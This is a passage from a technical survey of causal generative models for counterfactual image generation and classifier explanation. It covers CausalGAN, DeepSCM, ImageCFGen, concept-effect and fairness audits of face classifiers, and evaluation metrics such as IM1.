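The guarantee for several attributes needs a labeler with one output per combination of attribute values, or 512 outputs for nine attributes. Kocaoglu and colleagues used one output per attribute and proved that this is enough if the image fully determines its attributes, which they consider arguably true of CelebA. They also had to change the theorem's loss, which rewards the generator when the labeler succeeds and the anti-labeler fails. Once the generated faces look realistic, the two behave much alike, so these goals conflict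 and the faces gradually stop showing the requested attributes. To prevent this, they reduced the anti-labeler's weight during training by a factor of e roughly every pass through the data.

Intervening and conditioning give different results in the trained model. Conditioning on a moustache produced only men, whereas under do(moustache = 1) the share of men stays at the dataset's 42%, and the sample images include both men and women with moustaches. The theorem does not cover the extrapolation to women with moustaches, but Kocaoglu and colleagues report that it works when they do not train the model for very long. The difference is subtler for smiling, which is a cause of an open mouth. In the photographs, 76% of people with open mouths are smiling, compared with 48% of people overall, but intervening to open mouths should leave the share at 48%. Kocaoglu and colleagues acknowledge that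 their ten sample images may be too few to show this difference.

### Why CausalGAN cannot edit a photograph

Under do(moustache = 1), CausalGAN draws new noise for the other attributes and a new latent vector z for the image, so each run produces a new face. Adding a moustache to a photograph of a particular woman would require the z that reproduces that photograph. CausalGAN has no encoder to infer this z, so it cannot perform abduction.

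It can edit faces that it has generated, because their noise is known. Kocaoglu and colleagues fixed the noise and all the other attributes and moved one attribute gradually from 0 to 1. The theorem does not guarantee that such an edit shows the same person. For example, suppose that a single standard normal number, z, sets the width of the face. A generator could use z for clean-shaven faces and −z for faces with moustaches. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, both groups would contain the right mixture of wide and narrow faces, and the loss would be at its minimum, but adding a moustache would turn a wide face into a narrow one. In a footnote, Kocaoglu and colleagues note that many sets of functions and noise distributions explain the same data, and that their method learns one of them.

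Komanduri and colleagues classify CausalGAN's counterfactuals as heuristic, as opposed to those that follow Pearl's three steps. They put counterfactual generative networks, which Sauer and Geiger introduced in 2021, in the same class. These have separate generators for an object's shape m, its texture f and the background b, and combine them pixel by pixel as

x = m · f + (1 − m) · b

Mixing classes can produce an animal with the texture of a different object in an unlikely setting. Training a classifier on such images can make it rely on shape and ignore the background. But these networks also start from random noise, so they produce new images rather than altering a given one.

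### DeepSCM: recovering the noise

Pawlowski and colleagues designed their framework, usually called DeepSCM, to supply the missing abduction step. In a Markovian SCM, each noise term directly affects only its own variable, so abduction can infer each term separately from that variable's value and the values of its parents.

For continuous attributes, DeepSCM uses normalising flows. A flow is an invertible network that turns simple noise, usually standard normal, into data with a more complicated distribution. For x = f(u, parents), the log-density of the data is

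log p(x | parents) = log p(u) − log |∂f/∂u|, with u = f⁻¹(x, parents)

The last term accounts for stretching. For example, if f doubles the noise, it spreads the same probability over twice the range, which halves the density. Because the formula is exact, training can maximise the likelihood directly. Abduction runs the flow backwards and is also exact, so a flow is a bijective mechanism.

In the Morpho-MNIST experiment, the model computes intensity with a flow that shifts and scales the noise by amounts that depend on thickness, applies a logistic curve, and rescales the result to the observed range. The true equation for intensity has nearly the same form, so the test favours the model.

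The mechanism for a yes-or-no attribute cannot be inverted, because many noise values produce the same answer. Pawlowski and colleagues propose giving each category a score that depends on the parents, adding random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each score, and choosing the category with the highest total. Abduction then samples noise values that are consistent with the observed category. Suppose that 5% of young people and 40% of older people have grey hair. Under do(young = 0), a young person who already has grey hair keeps it, and one who does not gets it with probability (40 − 5)/95, or about 37%. Drawing new noise would instead remove the first person's grey hair 60% of the time, even though ageing makes grey hair more common. Pawlowski and colleagues did not need this procedure in their experiments, because the only categorical attribute, sex, had no parents.

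For images, a flow would be expensive, because each of its layers must have as many numbers as the image has pixels. DeepSCM therefore divides the image noise into two parts. A short code z, with 16 numbers for the digits, represents the overall appearance, and u contains one number per pixel. As in a VAE, an encoder infers z, and a decoder computes an expected value μ(z, a) for every pixel. The pixel noise is whatever remains:

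u = (x − μ(z, a)) / σ

Here σ is a constant. Running the decoder with the new attributes a′ and adding back the same pixel noise gives the counterfactual image:

x′ = μ(z, a′) + σu = x + [μ(z, a′) − μ(z, a)]

Suppose a pixel has brightness 200, and the decoder predicts 190 with the old attributes and 230 with the new ones. The counterfactual brightness is then 200 + (230 − 190) = 240. The decoder alone would return 230, and its output over the whole picture would lose the fine detail that u preserves. This is the same calculation as in an additive noise model, except that μ now depends on the code z, so the added difference follows the strokes of this particular digit.

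If the attributes do not change, the bracket is zero and the result is exactly the original picture. This is true even for an untrained encoder and decoder, so perfect reconstruction in DeepSCM is not evidence that z describes the image well. The pixel noise also preserves the decoder's errors. If the decoder misses the faint edge of a stroke, that edge stays in its old place when the stroke gets thicker.

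### Digits and brain scans

On Morpho-MNIST, DeepSCM came closest to the true counterfactual images when it included a link from thickness to intensity. This version also fitted intensity better, with an average log-likelihood of −4.30, compared with −5.19 without the link. It produced sensible images, with some artefacts, for requests far from the training data, such as a thick but very dim 0 and a 2 with a thickness of 5, twice the average.

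Pawlowski and colleagues then applied DeepSCM to 13,750 brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study, using one horizontal slice per person at 64 × 64 pixels. They trained it on 70% of the scans and kept the rest for validation and testing. In their causal graph, age and sex affect brain volume, age and brain volume affect the volume of the ventricles (fluid-filled cavities in the brain), and both volumes affect the image.

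Increasing a person's age made the brain slightly smaller and the ventricles slightly larger. Changing brain volume directly instead made the ventricles shrink or grow with the brain, because the learned equations give smaller brains smaller ventricles. Changing ventricle volume mostly affected the area around the ventricles. In each case, the folds of the brain's surface, which differ from person to person, stayed recognisable.

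These results are plausible, but nobody could compare them with the true counterfactuals. Pawlowski and colleagues suggest that a second scan of the same person several years later could serve as an approximate counterfactual for age. The aged scan will also lack any sign of ageing other than a change in the two volumes, because the graph has no direct arrow from age to the image.

The paper lists further limitations. The method needs complete data and no hidden confounding, and the decoder may not cleanly separate the roles of z and the attributes. With such flexible networks, the data also may not determine a unique counterfactual.

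### ImageCFGen

Pawlowski and colleagues also described an adversarial alternative for the image mechanism but did not test it. Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020) developed one, ImageCFGen, in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*. They expected a GAN to produce more realistic faces than a VAE, which mattered because they wanted to use the images to audit a classifier of facial attractiveness.

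ImageCFGen starts from a known graph over the attributes and estimates one equation per attribute by maximum likelihood:

a_i = g_i(parents of a_i, ε_i)

After an intervention, it works down the graph, recomputing each affected attribute with its original noise to produce a full set of new attributes, a_c.

For the digits, thickness affects intensity, while slant and digit class are independent of both. The main experiments on faces use black hair, blond hair, brown hair, pale skin and bangs, with no causal arrows between them. Changing one attribute therefore leaves the others unchanged, so switching on black hair does not switch off blond hair, although hardly anyone has both. In an additional experiment, youth affects grey hair, eyeglasses and a receding hairline.

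The image mechanism is based on adversarially learned inference (ALI), a 2016 method that trains an encoder E alongside the generator G. The discriminator receives triples of an image, a code and a set of attributes. Some triples contain a real image and the code that the encoder assigns to it. The others contain a random code and the image that the generator makes from it. The training objective is

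min over G and E, max over D: E[log D(x, E(x, a), a)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z, a), z, a))]

where the E before each square bracket denotes an average. Realistic images are not enough to make the two kinds of triple indistinguishable. The images must also be paired with the right codes. If a photograph shows a face turned to the left, its code has to be one from which the generator produces such faces. This pushes the encoder towards being the inverse of the generator.

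In practice, ALI's reconstructions are often inaccurate, and its images are less realistic than those of newer GANs. Dash and colleagues made two changes. They replaced the generator with the one from StyleGAN, a more powerful architecture for realistic faces. After adversarial training, they also froze the generator and fine-tuned the encoder to reduce two errors:

‖x − G(E(x, a), a)‖ and ‖z − E(G(z, a), a)‖

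Fine-tuning adjusts the encoder to reduce two errors while the generator stays frozen. The first error is the difference between an image and its reconstruction. The second is the difference between a random code and the code that the encoder recovers from the image generated from it. The fine-tuning is called cyclic because each path returns to its starting point. It can only improve the encoder's choice of codes, so it cannot help if no code makes the generator produce a particular face.

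The counterfactual image is then

x_c = G(E(x, a), a_c)

The encoder performs abduction with the original attributes, and the generator combines the recovered code with the new attributes. Unlike DeepSCM, this method has no pixel noise to restore lost detail, so it would return 230 instead of 240 in the earlier single-pixel example. The counterfactual loses anything about the person that neither the code nor the attributes capture.

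### What the validity proof assumes

Dash and colleagues prove that this formula gives a valid causal counterfactual. Let the true image mechanism be x = g(a, ε). Abduction gives ε = g⁻¹(x, a), so the true counterfactual is

g(a_c, g⁻¹(x, a))

If G equals g and E equals g⁻¹, ImageCFGen computes the same counterfactual. The algebra is simple, so the proof's value depends on whether its assumptions hold.

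One assumption of the proof is that the true SCM belongs to a class whose equations are uniquely determined by the graph and the data. Dash and colleagues give linear equations with Gaussian noise as an example. The assumption is reasonable for continuous attributes, since a known graph and additive noise determine the counterfactual under mild conditions. But the example does not cover the step from attributes to pixels, which is far from linear, or the yes-or-no attributes of CelebA. The proof inverts every attribute equation, and the equations for these yes-or-no attributes have no inverse.

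The proof also assumes that the encoder and generator are optimal "and thus correspond to the true structural equations", but minimising the training losses does not ensure this correspondence. For example, a generator could use z for clean-shaven faces and −z for faces with moustaches, and the encoder could make the same switch. The discriminator could not distinguish the two kinds of triple, every reconstruction would be perfect and both cyclic errors would be zero. But adding a moustache to a wide face would still make it narrow. Networks that share most of their weights across attribute values may be unlikely to learn such a switch, but the proof does not rule it out.

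Dash and colleagues acknowledge this problem, citing Karimi and colleagues, and call their assumption of unique equations a simplification. The proof therefore shows that the formula is correct if the learned equations are correct, but it doesn't establish whether training finds the correct equations.

### Tests on digits and faces

For the digits, Dash and colleagues requested a range of attribute values and measured the values in the resulting images. For thickness, ImageCFGen had a median error of 0.408 and DeepSCM 0.253, or about 16% and 10% of the average thickness of 2.5. For intensity, on a scale from 64 to 255, ImageCFGen did slightly better, with an error of 10.74 compared with 12.52, so neither method is clearly better overall.

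They also changed the digit class, which DeepSCM's experiments had left in the image noise. A separate classifier recognised the requested digit in 97.3% of the results, close to its 98.3% validation accuracy. All these tests check only whether the requested change appears, not whether the rest of the handwriting stays the same.

Dash and colleagues compared their improved model with plain ALI on CelebA. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) uses features from a pretrained network to measure how much generated images differ overall from real ones.

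| Measure (lower is better) | Plain ALI | ImageCFGen |
|---|---|---|
| FID | 67.1 | 21.3 |
| Reconstruction error (mean squared) | 0.177 | 0.103 |
| Code error (mean absolute) | 1.938 | 0.940 |

The new model is much better on all three measures, but the code error is still large. Each number in z comes from a standard normal distribution, so an encoder that always returned zero would have an average error of about 0.80 per number. If Dash and colleagues averaged the error in this usual way, their encoder did no better. It then fails to meet the proof's assumption that the encoder recovers the noise accurately. The error is a poor guide to which features of a face the encoder preserves, because some numbers in z may hardly affect the image.

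Dash and colleagues also compared the edited faces with those from DeepSCM. ImageCFGen changed hair colour and skin colour and added bangs, while DeepSCM changed the colours only partly and failed to add bangs. This comparison is weaker evidence than the one on digits. No version of DeepSCM had been published for CelebA, so Dash and colleagues built one with an autoencoder they chose themselves, and they judged the results by eye. DeepSCM's incomplete edits may also be partly due to its pixel noise, which would carry over any detail of the old hair that the decoder missed.

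In a further test, people saw ten pairs of images, each with a reconstruction and a counterfactual, and picked the one that looked edited. The 66 responses averaged 5.15 correct answers out of 10, close to the 5 expected from guessing. The edits therefore added no visible signs of manipulation beyond those already in the reconstructions. Participants did not compare either image with the original photograph, so the test does not show that the person stayed the same.

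### What imperfect reconstruction means for abduction

Running the generator with the recovered code and the original attributes should return the original photograph:

x_r = G(E(x, a), a)

If the reconstruction x_r differs from the original image x, the two networks have not represented x exactly. The person in x_r might have a slightly different nose or be missing an earring. The counterfactual is generated from the same code, so it shows what would have happened to the person in x_r rather than x.

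Reconstruction error matters when a classifier scores the images. Suppose the classifier gives the original photograph a score of 0.70, the reconstruction 0.55 and the counterfactual with pale skin 0.60. Reconstruction lowered the score by 0.15, and the change of skin colour then raised it by 0.05. Comparing the counterfactual with the original would wrongly suggest that pale skin lowered the score by 0.10. Dash and colleagues therefore compare each counterfactual with the reconstruction, so that the drop caused by reconstruction is not attributed to skin colour. However, the effect of 0.05 is measured on the reconstructed face. The classifier may respond differently to the same change in the original photograph, especially if the reconstruction has lost something that the classifier relies on.

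Averaging over many faces may not solve this, because reconstruction errors can be systematic. A generator may reproduce common features well and lose rare ones, such as unusual glasses or a scar. The audit would then measure how the classifier treats typical versions of the people in the dataset. Dash and colleagues warn that the generator can fail in unknown ways, and call ImageCFGen an early prototype unsuitable for deployment.

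## Explaining a classifier with the generated images, 2019–2024

The difference between a classifier's scores for an image and for its counterfactual shows how one change affects the score for that one image. Between 2019 and 2024, researchers used such differences to trace single errors and to audit whole classifiers for bias. Their measures look similar but differ in which attributes an intervention may change and in whether they keep the noise of the original case.

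### Tracing an error to the floor colour

Parafita and Vitrià adapted CausalGAN's causal controller to explain individual predictions. In CausalGAN, the network for each attribute takes noise as an input and outputs a value. In their *distributional causal graph*, the network takes only the attribute's parents and outputs the parameters of a probability distribution, such as the probability of a beard. The noise enters afterwards, when the model draws a value. For a normally distributed attribute, this step is

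x = μ(parents) + σ(parents) · e

where e is standard normal. Because the distribution is explicit, the model can compute how probable any set of attributes is, and it trains by maximum likelihood without a discriminator.

For a continuous attribute, one could recover the random term e and reuse it. For a categorical attribute, the counterfactual depends on an arbitrary ordering of the categories. Suppose three categories have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and an intervention on a parent changes these to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. One can draw a category by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces of these lengths and picking a random number e in it. If the pieces are in the order 1, 2, 3, a case in category 1 has e below 0.5, so after the intervention it can stay in category 1 or move to category 2, but never to category 3. If the order is 2, 1, 3, which fits the data equally well, a case in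 category 1 can move to category 3 but never to category 2.

Parafita and Vitrià therefore skip abduction. After an intervention, they resample every attribute downstream of it and leave the others unchanged. Like Karimi and colleagues' subpopulation method, their method estimates an average effect for inputs that share the unaffected attributes, not a causal counterfactual.

They also needed a generator that could alter a given image, and found none that was good enough. They tried two autoencoder-based face editors, Fader Networks and AttGAN, but image quality fell as more attributes changed at once. This is a serious problem because one intervention can change many attributes. Such editors also learn only from realistic faces, so when used to add a moustache to a woman's face, they may fail to add it or may make the face less feminine.

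Parafita and Vitrià used these failures to derive requirements for a counterfactual generator. It has to handle every combination of attributes that an intervention can produce, however rare in the data. Its training should penalise differences from the original image only in features that the causal graph leaves out, since the other features are supposed to change. It also needs a discriminator, because an image can satisfy an attribute classifier without looking real.

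For their experiment, they avoided the problem by using 3D Shapes, a dataset of 480,000 computer-drawn images of an object in a room. The dataset contains every combination of six factors (the hues of the floor, wall and object, the object's shape and size, and the camera angle), so they could look up a counterfactual image instead of generating it.

Parafita and Vitrià sampled these images through an artificial causal process. Each image was randomly assigned a type, 0 or 1, which was not visible but influenced other factors, including the floor hue. The classifier had to infer the type from the picture. They also made brightness depend on the average of the floor and wall hues, and discarded every sample whose brightness fell outside a narrow middle range. Among the remaining images, a high floor hue tended to go with a low wall hue. Wall hue therefore correlated with type, although neither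 influenced the other.

Parafita and Vitrià then took an image of type 0 that the classifier had assigned to type 1. For each possible value of each attribute, they drew 100 sets of counterfactual attributes, looked up the images and averaged the classifier's scores. Only changing the floor hue reliably corrected the prediction. The floor hue was between 0.2 and 0.4, and a value between 0.6 and 0.9 would have given the right answer. They concluded that floor hue had caused the error.

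The experiment explained one prediction and changed one attribute at a time, so it could miss an error that depends on two attributes together. The images were looked up, not generated, so they contain no generation errors, but the attribute model was imperfect. It fitted the hues worst, partly because it treated hue as a line from 0 to 1, even though 0 and 1 are the same colour.

### The average effect of a concept

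Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, asked about a classifier's behaviour in general. Suppose cars often appear in photographs of bicycles, but a bicycle classifier gives the same output when someone edits the cars out. An explanation based on correlation may still report that cars matter to the classifier. The causal concept effect measures what happens when the concept C, a yes-or-no attribute, changes by intervention:

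CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here f(I) is the classifier's output for image I, and E is an average over images. Statisticians call this quantity an average treatment effect.

The definition assumes that one can change a concept without changing the others, so it excludes any effect a concept has by changing other attributes. For the earlier classifier that labels a digit "bold" by its intensity alone, the causal concept effect of thickness is zero, even though thicker digits are brighter and more often labeled "bold".

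Goyal and colleagues estimated the effect with a conditional VAE that takes the concept and the class label as inputs. One version, Dec-CaCE, draws a random code, decodes it with and without the concept, and averages the difference in the classifier's scores. The other, EncDec-CaCE, encodes a real image, decodes it with the concept switched, and compares the result with the original. It can explain a chosen set of images, such as those the classifier gets wrong.

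They compared these estimates with two measures based on correlation. ConExp is the difference between the classifier's average output on images with the concept and on images without it. TCAV, a method from 2018, finds a direction in the network's internal activations that corresponds to the concept and reports the share of images for which a small step in that direction raises the class score.

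On three datasets, Goyal and colleagues could edit the concept directly and so compute its true effect. BARS contains red and green bars, and the classifier must distinguish horizontal bars from vertical ones. In COCO-Miniplaces, they pasted the same object into photographs of bathrooms and showers, which are easy to confuse. They varied how strongly the colour or object correlated with the class.

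| Dataset and share of each class with the concept | True effect | Dec-CaCE | EncDec-CaCE | ConExp | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARS, 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| BARS, 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BARS, 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| COCO-Miniplaces, 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| COCO-Miniplaces, 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
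| COCO-Miniplaces, 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.94 |

The first row shows how a correlation in the data can make color seem to affect a classifier. When 60% of horizontal bars and 40% of vertical bars are red, a classifier that responds only to orientation will label about 60% of red bars and 40% of green bars as horizontal. ConExp is then about 0.2, although repainting a bar doesn't change the classifier's output.

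Dec-CaCE came close to the true effect throughout, but EncDec-CaCE often estimated half of it or less, possibly because the code inferred from a red bar still contains some information about its colour, so switching the concept input changes the colour only partly. This matters for explaining real photographs, because only EncDec-CaCE starts from a given image. EncDec-CaCE did much better on coloured MNIST digits. Both CaCE estimates there were within 0.005 of the true effects, which ranged from 0.058 to 0.094, while ConExp gave 0.118 to 0.154.

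Goyal and colleagues also studied classifiers that predict gender from CelebA photographs, trained on sets in which blond hair correlated with gender to different degrees. The true effect of blond hair is unknown for these photographs, so they compared their estimates with one based on edits from StarGAN, another image generator. In the most biased setting, the estimated effect was 0.52 with StarGAN, 0.59 with Dec-CaCE, 0.51 with EncDec-CaCE and 0.75 with ConExp. This comparison is weaker evidence than the other tests because two generators trained on the same photographs can make the same mistakes.

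For cases without a known answer, they proposed two checks. The class label should have a large effect, and a randomly assigned dummy label should have almost none. On the coloured digits, the class label's effect was 0.152, out of a maximum of 0.2, and the dummy label's was 0.003. Failing either check suggests that an estimate is badly wrong, but an estimate can pass both and still be wrong.

### ImageCFGen's importance and bias scores

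Dash and colleagues defined their scores for individual photographs and their counterfactuals. For a photograph x with attributes a, the importance of a yes-or-no attribute a_i is

importance = y(a_i ← 1 | x, a) − y(a_i ← 0 | x, a)

where each y is the classifier's output on a version of this photograph with a_i set to the value shown. Averaging over photographs gives a global importance. Unlike the causal concept effect, the score includes effects that run through other attributes, because ImageCFGen recomputes everything downstream of a_i before it generates the image.

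The bias score uses the classifier's final yes-or-no labels:

bias = P(0 → 1) − P(1 → 0)

Here P(0 → 1) is the share of images whose reconstruction is labeled 0 and whose counterfactual is labeled 1, and P(1 → 0) is the share with the opposite change. The score equals the change in the share of images labeled 1 and ranges from −1 to 1.

Using the reconstruction as the baseline avoids counting defects it shares with the counterfactual as effects of the attribute. EncDec-CaCE compares a generated image with the original, so it can count such defects as effects.

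The bias can be zero even when an attribute affects the classifier, because changes in opposite directions cancel. If changing the attribute makes 10% of faces gain the positive label and another 10% lose it, the bias is zero although 20% of the labels have changed. Dash and colleagues offer a proof that zero bias implies counterfactual fairness, which requires that changing a sensitive attribute would leave the classifier's output unchanged for every individual. Their proof replaces this requirement with an equality between population averages, so it does not establish fairness for individuals.

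### Auditing an attractiveness classifier

Dash and colleagues trained a classifier on CelebA's "attractive" label and sampled 10,000 test photographs. For each attribute they added, they used only photographs that lacked it. They also tested two ordinary image edits, a horizontal flip and an increase in brightness.

| Change | Labels that changed | Of these, changed to "attractive" | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
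| Horizontal flip | 7.3% | 43.6% | −0.009 |
| Brightness | 19.2% | 49.8% | −0.001 |
| Black hair | 10.3% | 58.6% | 0.018 |
| Black hair, pale skin | 18.0% | 93.7% | 0.158 |
| Blond hair | 11.5% | 41.3% | −0.020 |
| Blond hair, pale skin | 15.5% | 73.8% | 0.073 |
| Brown hair | 9.9% | 70.4% | 0.041 |
| Brown hair, pale skin | 18.6% | 94.2% | 0.164 |
| Bangs | 10.6% | 52.6% | 0.005 |

Changing faces to have black hair and pale skin gave about 17% of them the "attractive" label and removed it from 1%. Changing brightness altered even more labels, but almost equally in both directions. Brightness alone therefore does not explain the classifier's bias toward pale skin.

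Dash and colleagues conclude that the classifier is biased by both skin and hair colour, though the evidence for skin colour is much stronger. They count only values beyond 0.05 as significant, and no hair colour passes that threshold on its own. Adding pale skin raises the bias by 0.09 to 0.14, depending on the hair colour. By their importance score, pale skin is also the strongest influence towards "attractive", and baldness is the strongest against it.

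The paper is inconsistent about blond hair with pale skin. According to its text, 74% of the changed labels went from attractive to not attractive, but its results table gives the opposite direction and a positive bias. A later table also gives a positive bias for this combination, 0.077, so the error is probably in the text.

The audit also depends on what the generator learned to draw as pale skin. The two annotators in the study by Wu and colleagues disagreed about pale skin in 237 of 1,000 photographs and about attractiveness in 377. CelebA's labels for pale skin conflicted in 144 of 5,068 pairs of duplicate photographs, although only 492 of these 10,136 photographs were labelled pale. If the photographs labelled pale also tend to show studio lighting or makeup, the generator may add some of that when it makes skin paler, and the audit would attribute the combined effect to skin colour.

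Dash and colleagues also audited the classifier with the causal graph in which age affects hair and glasses. Making young faces older gave a bias of −0.136, and making older faces younger gave 0.087. These figures include the effects of hair and glasses, so they do not measure how the classifier responds to an older face with the same hair.

### Reducing the bias

The same images can help to retrain the classifier. Dash and colleagues added a penalty for treating a reconstruction x_r and its counterfactual x_c differently:

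loss = classification error on x + λ · (logit(x_r) − logit(x_c))²

The logit is the classifier's raw score before conversion into a probability, and λ was 1. From the retrained versions of the classifier with at least 80% accuracy, the researchers kept the one with the lowest bias.

For pale skin, the bias fell from 0.159 to 0.032 with black hair and from 0.154 to 0.012 with brown hair. With blond hair, it went from 0.077 to −0.041. Accuracy fell slightly, from 82.6% to 82.3%.

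This shows that the penalty works on images from ImageCFGen. It is weaker evidence about real people, because the same generator made the images used to retrain the classifier and to measure its bias. A classifier could learn to ignore the way ImageCFGen lightens skin and still favour pale people in real photographs. Testing that would require photographs from another source.

### Sufficiency and necessity

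An average effect does not show how often a change would reverse a decision. Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, used two probabilities that Pearl had defined for this purpose. Let A be a yes-or-no attribute and Y the classifier's label:

sufficiency = P(Y would be 1 if A were 1 | A = 0, Y = 0)

necessity = P(Y would be 0 if A were 0 | A = 1, Y = 1)

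The sufficiency of makeup for attractiveness is the share of faces without makeup labelled unattractive that would be labelled attractive if they had makeup. Its necessity is the share of faces with makeup labelled attractive that would lose that label without makeup.

Average effects do not determine these shares. Suppose the classifier labels 50 of 100 faces attractive without makeup and would label 70 attractive with it. If no face loses the label when makeup is added, 20 of the other 50 gain it, and sufficiency is 0.4. If 30 faces lose the label, all 50 of the others must gain it, and sufficiency is 1. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) notes that Pearl had shown that these probabilities can in general be determined only to within a range. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, therefore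 give intervals for their explanations of CelebA classifiers when the causal model is only partly known.

Alipour and colleagues obtained single numbers because their generator supplies one counterfactual for each image. They took StyleGAN2, a pretrained face generator, and trained a small network, the *shift predictor*, to move a face's latent code from z to a new code ẑ that shows the requested attributes. Training minimises

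attribute error + γ · ‖ẑ − z‖

One term uses an attribute classifier to check whether the generated face has the requested attributes. The other keeps the new code close to the old one, and γ sets the balance between them. StyleGAN2 generated the 200 faces in the experiment, so their codes were already known and no encoder was needed.

The method learns no equations linking one attribute to another. Alipour and colleagues assumed that their six attributes (blond hair, heavy makeup, baldness, moustache, youth and maleness) were independent, but changing one often changed others in the generated images. They describe this as realistic because attributes occur together in real faces. In their conclusion, however, they acknowledge that the method does not separate the attributes' effects. For example, if adding makeup also makes a face look younger, the score for makeup includes part of the effect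 of youth.

To check the scores, they explained a logistic regression that predicts attractiveness from the attribute values alone, so its weights were known. Maleness, moustache and baldness had negative weights, and increasing them scored high on necessity because it often removed the "attractive" label. Youth and heavy makeup had high positive weights, and increasing them scored highest on sufficiency. The agreement is reassuring but rough, because it covers only which attributes rank highest, not the size of the scores.

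They then explained a neural network trained to predict attractiveness. Increasing heavy makeup, blond hair or youth was most often sufficient to gain the "attractive" label. ImageCFGen's audit instead found a slightly negative bias for blond hair alone. The two studies examined different classifiers, so both results may be right. Their methods also differ in that ImageCFGen receives the other attributes as separate inputs and holds them fixed, while the shift predictor can change them along with the hair.

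### Shapley values and searches over attributes

ImageCFGen's scores apply only to yes-or-no attributes and two-class classifiers. In *Causal Generative Explainers using Counterfactual Inference*, Taylor-Melanson, Sadeghi and Matwin extended the approach to a classifier that distinguishes the ten Morpho-MNIST digits. They used ImageCFGen and DeepSCM to generate the images.

One of their methods measures the importance of attributes with Shapley values, which divide a prediction's difference from a typical prediction among the inputs. The Shapley value of an input is the change that it makes to the prediction, averaged over all orders in which one could add the inputs. The digit classifier takes pixels as input, so Taylor-Melanson and colleagues first defined a classifier of attributes:

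f̂(a) = average of f(G(z, a)) over random codes z

They drew four codes for each set of attributes, generated a digit from each code and averaged the classifier's outputs. Slant and thickness mattered more than intensity, and many of the most important attributes ranked in a similar order with both generators.

Because the codes are random, these values describe digits with the given attributes in general and do not depend on the original digit's handwriting. Four digits are also a small sample of handwriting styles. The calculation treats thickness and intensity as separate inputs, so it attributes the effect to intensity if thickness changes a prediction only by making the digit brighter.

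Taylor-Melanson and colleagues also varied one attribute of a digit, this time keeping its code, and examined which pixels the classifier relied on. Thickening a 4 made the classifier more likely to confuse it with a 9. Thicker digits also kept their classification with fewer pixels, but the researchers attribute this to intensity, which increases with thickness in the causal graph.

Their last method searches for a counterfactual explanation, as Wachter and colleagues did, but changes attributes instead of pixels. It looks for new attributes a′ that minimise

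λ · (highest score of any other class − score of the target class) + ‖x′(a′) − x‖₁

where x′(a′) is the counterfactual image with attributes a′, the last term adds up the pixel differences from the original, and λ was 10. A simpler version needs no access to the classifier's gradients. It moves step by step from the original digit label to the target label and stops as soon as the classifier's answer changes.

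In the experiments, both versions searched only over the digit label. They could produce blends, such as a digit whose label is 60% "4" and 40% "9". The causal model has no such label values, so these images are not causal counterfactuals. The images also explain little about the classifier, because the digit label is what it is supposed to detect. Showing that the classifier would call a 4 a 9 if it looked more like a 9 doesn't reveal whether it also relies on slant or thickness.

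### What IM1 and a second classifier can establish

Taylor-Melanson and colleagues compared their images with those from OmniXAI, an open-source toolkit whose counterfactual method searches over pixels. Their main measure was IM1, which *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (2019) introduced. It uses two autoencoders, one trained only on images of the target class and the other only on images of the original class:

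IM1 = reconstruction error of the target-class autoencoder / reconstruction error of the original-class autoencoder

A value below 1 means that, as measured by these autoencoders, the counterfactual resembles the target class more than the original class.

| Method | IM1 (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Gradient search, ImageCFGen | 0.65 |
| Gradient search, DeepSCM | 0.65 |
| Step-by-step search, ImageCFGen | 1.11 |
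| Step-by-step search, DeepSCM | 1.24 |
| OmniXAI, contrastive method | 1.54 |
| OmniXAI, counterfactual method | 2.89 |

The gap between 0.65 and 2.89 shows that the gradient search produces images much more like the target digit. This is unsurprising because the generators were trained to generate digits with a given label, while OmniXAI's method only has to change the classifier's prediction. The step-by-step search stops at the first image that changes the prediction, which probably explains why its values exceed 1.

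IM1 is less reliable on more complicated images. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) tested it on faces from CelebA-HQ, a high-quality version of CelebA, with counterfactuals that switched a makeup label. A pixel search that made tiny, unrealistic changes scored 0.98, slightly better than the 1.03 of a generative method with much more convincing images. Autoencoders may overlook tiny changes. IM1 values from different papers are also hard to compare, because each group trains its own autoencoders and the values depend on how the pixels are scaled. A companion measure, IM2, has worse problems, and *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties* (2021) leaves it out because it failed a sanity check.

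Hvilshøj and colleagues proposed another test, the oracle score, which is the share of counterfactuals on which a second classifier agrees with the one being explained. Adversarial perturbations often exploit the weaknesses of one network, so a second network may not respond to them. Taylor-Melanson and colleagues also used this test, and their gradient search again did best.

Agreement between two classifiers is evidence that a change is not specific to one network, but the change may still not be meaningful, because some adversarial perturbations alter the predictions of both. On CelebA-HQ, the pixel search, which made unrealistic changes, still reached 83% agreement, compared with 90% for the generative method. Two networks trained on the same data may also share a bias. If both associate pale skin with attractiveness, they will agree about a face that became paler, even if nothing else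 changed.

The choice of second classifier may matter less when the aim is only to rank methods. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* repeated its evaluation with six independently trained classifiers of quite different quality. All six gave nearly the same ranking, with an average rank correlation of 0.95 (1 means identical rankings).

Neither IM1 nor the oracle score measures whether a counterfactual preserves the original case. Suppose a generator ignores its input and returns the same clear 2 whenever someone requests a 2. The target-class autoencoder would reconstruct it well and both classifiers would recognise it, so the generator would do well on both measures. But the image would keep nothing of the original digit's handwriting, and the difference between the classifier's scores for the original and the counterfactual would combine the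 effect of the new label with that of every other change.

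## Diffusion models as structural functions, 2022–2025

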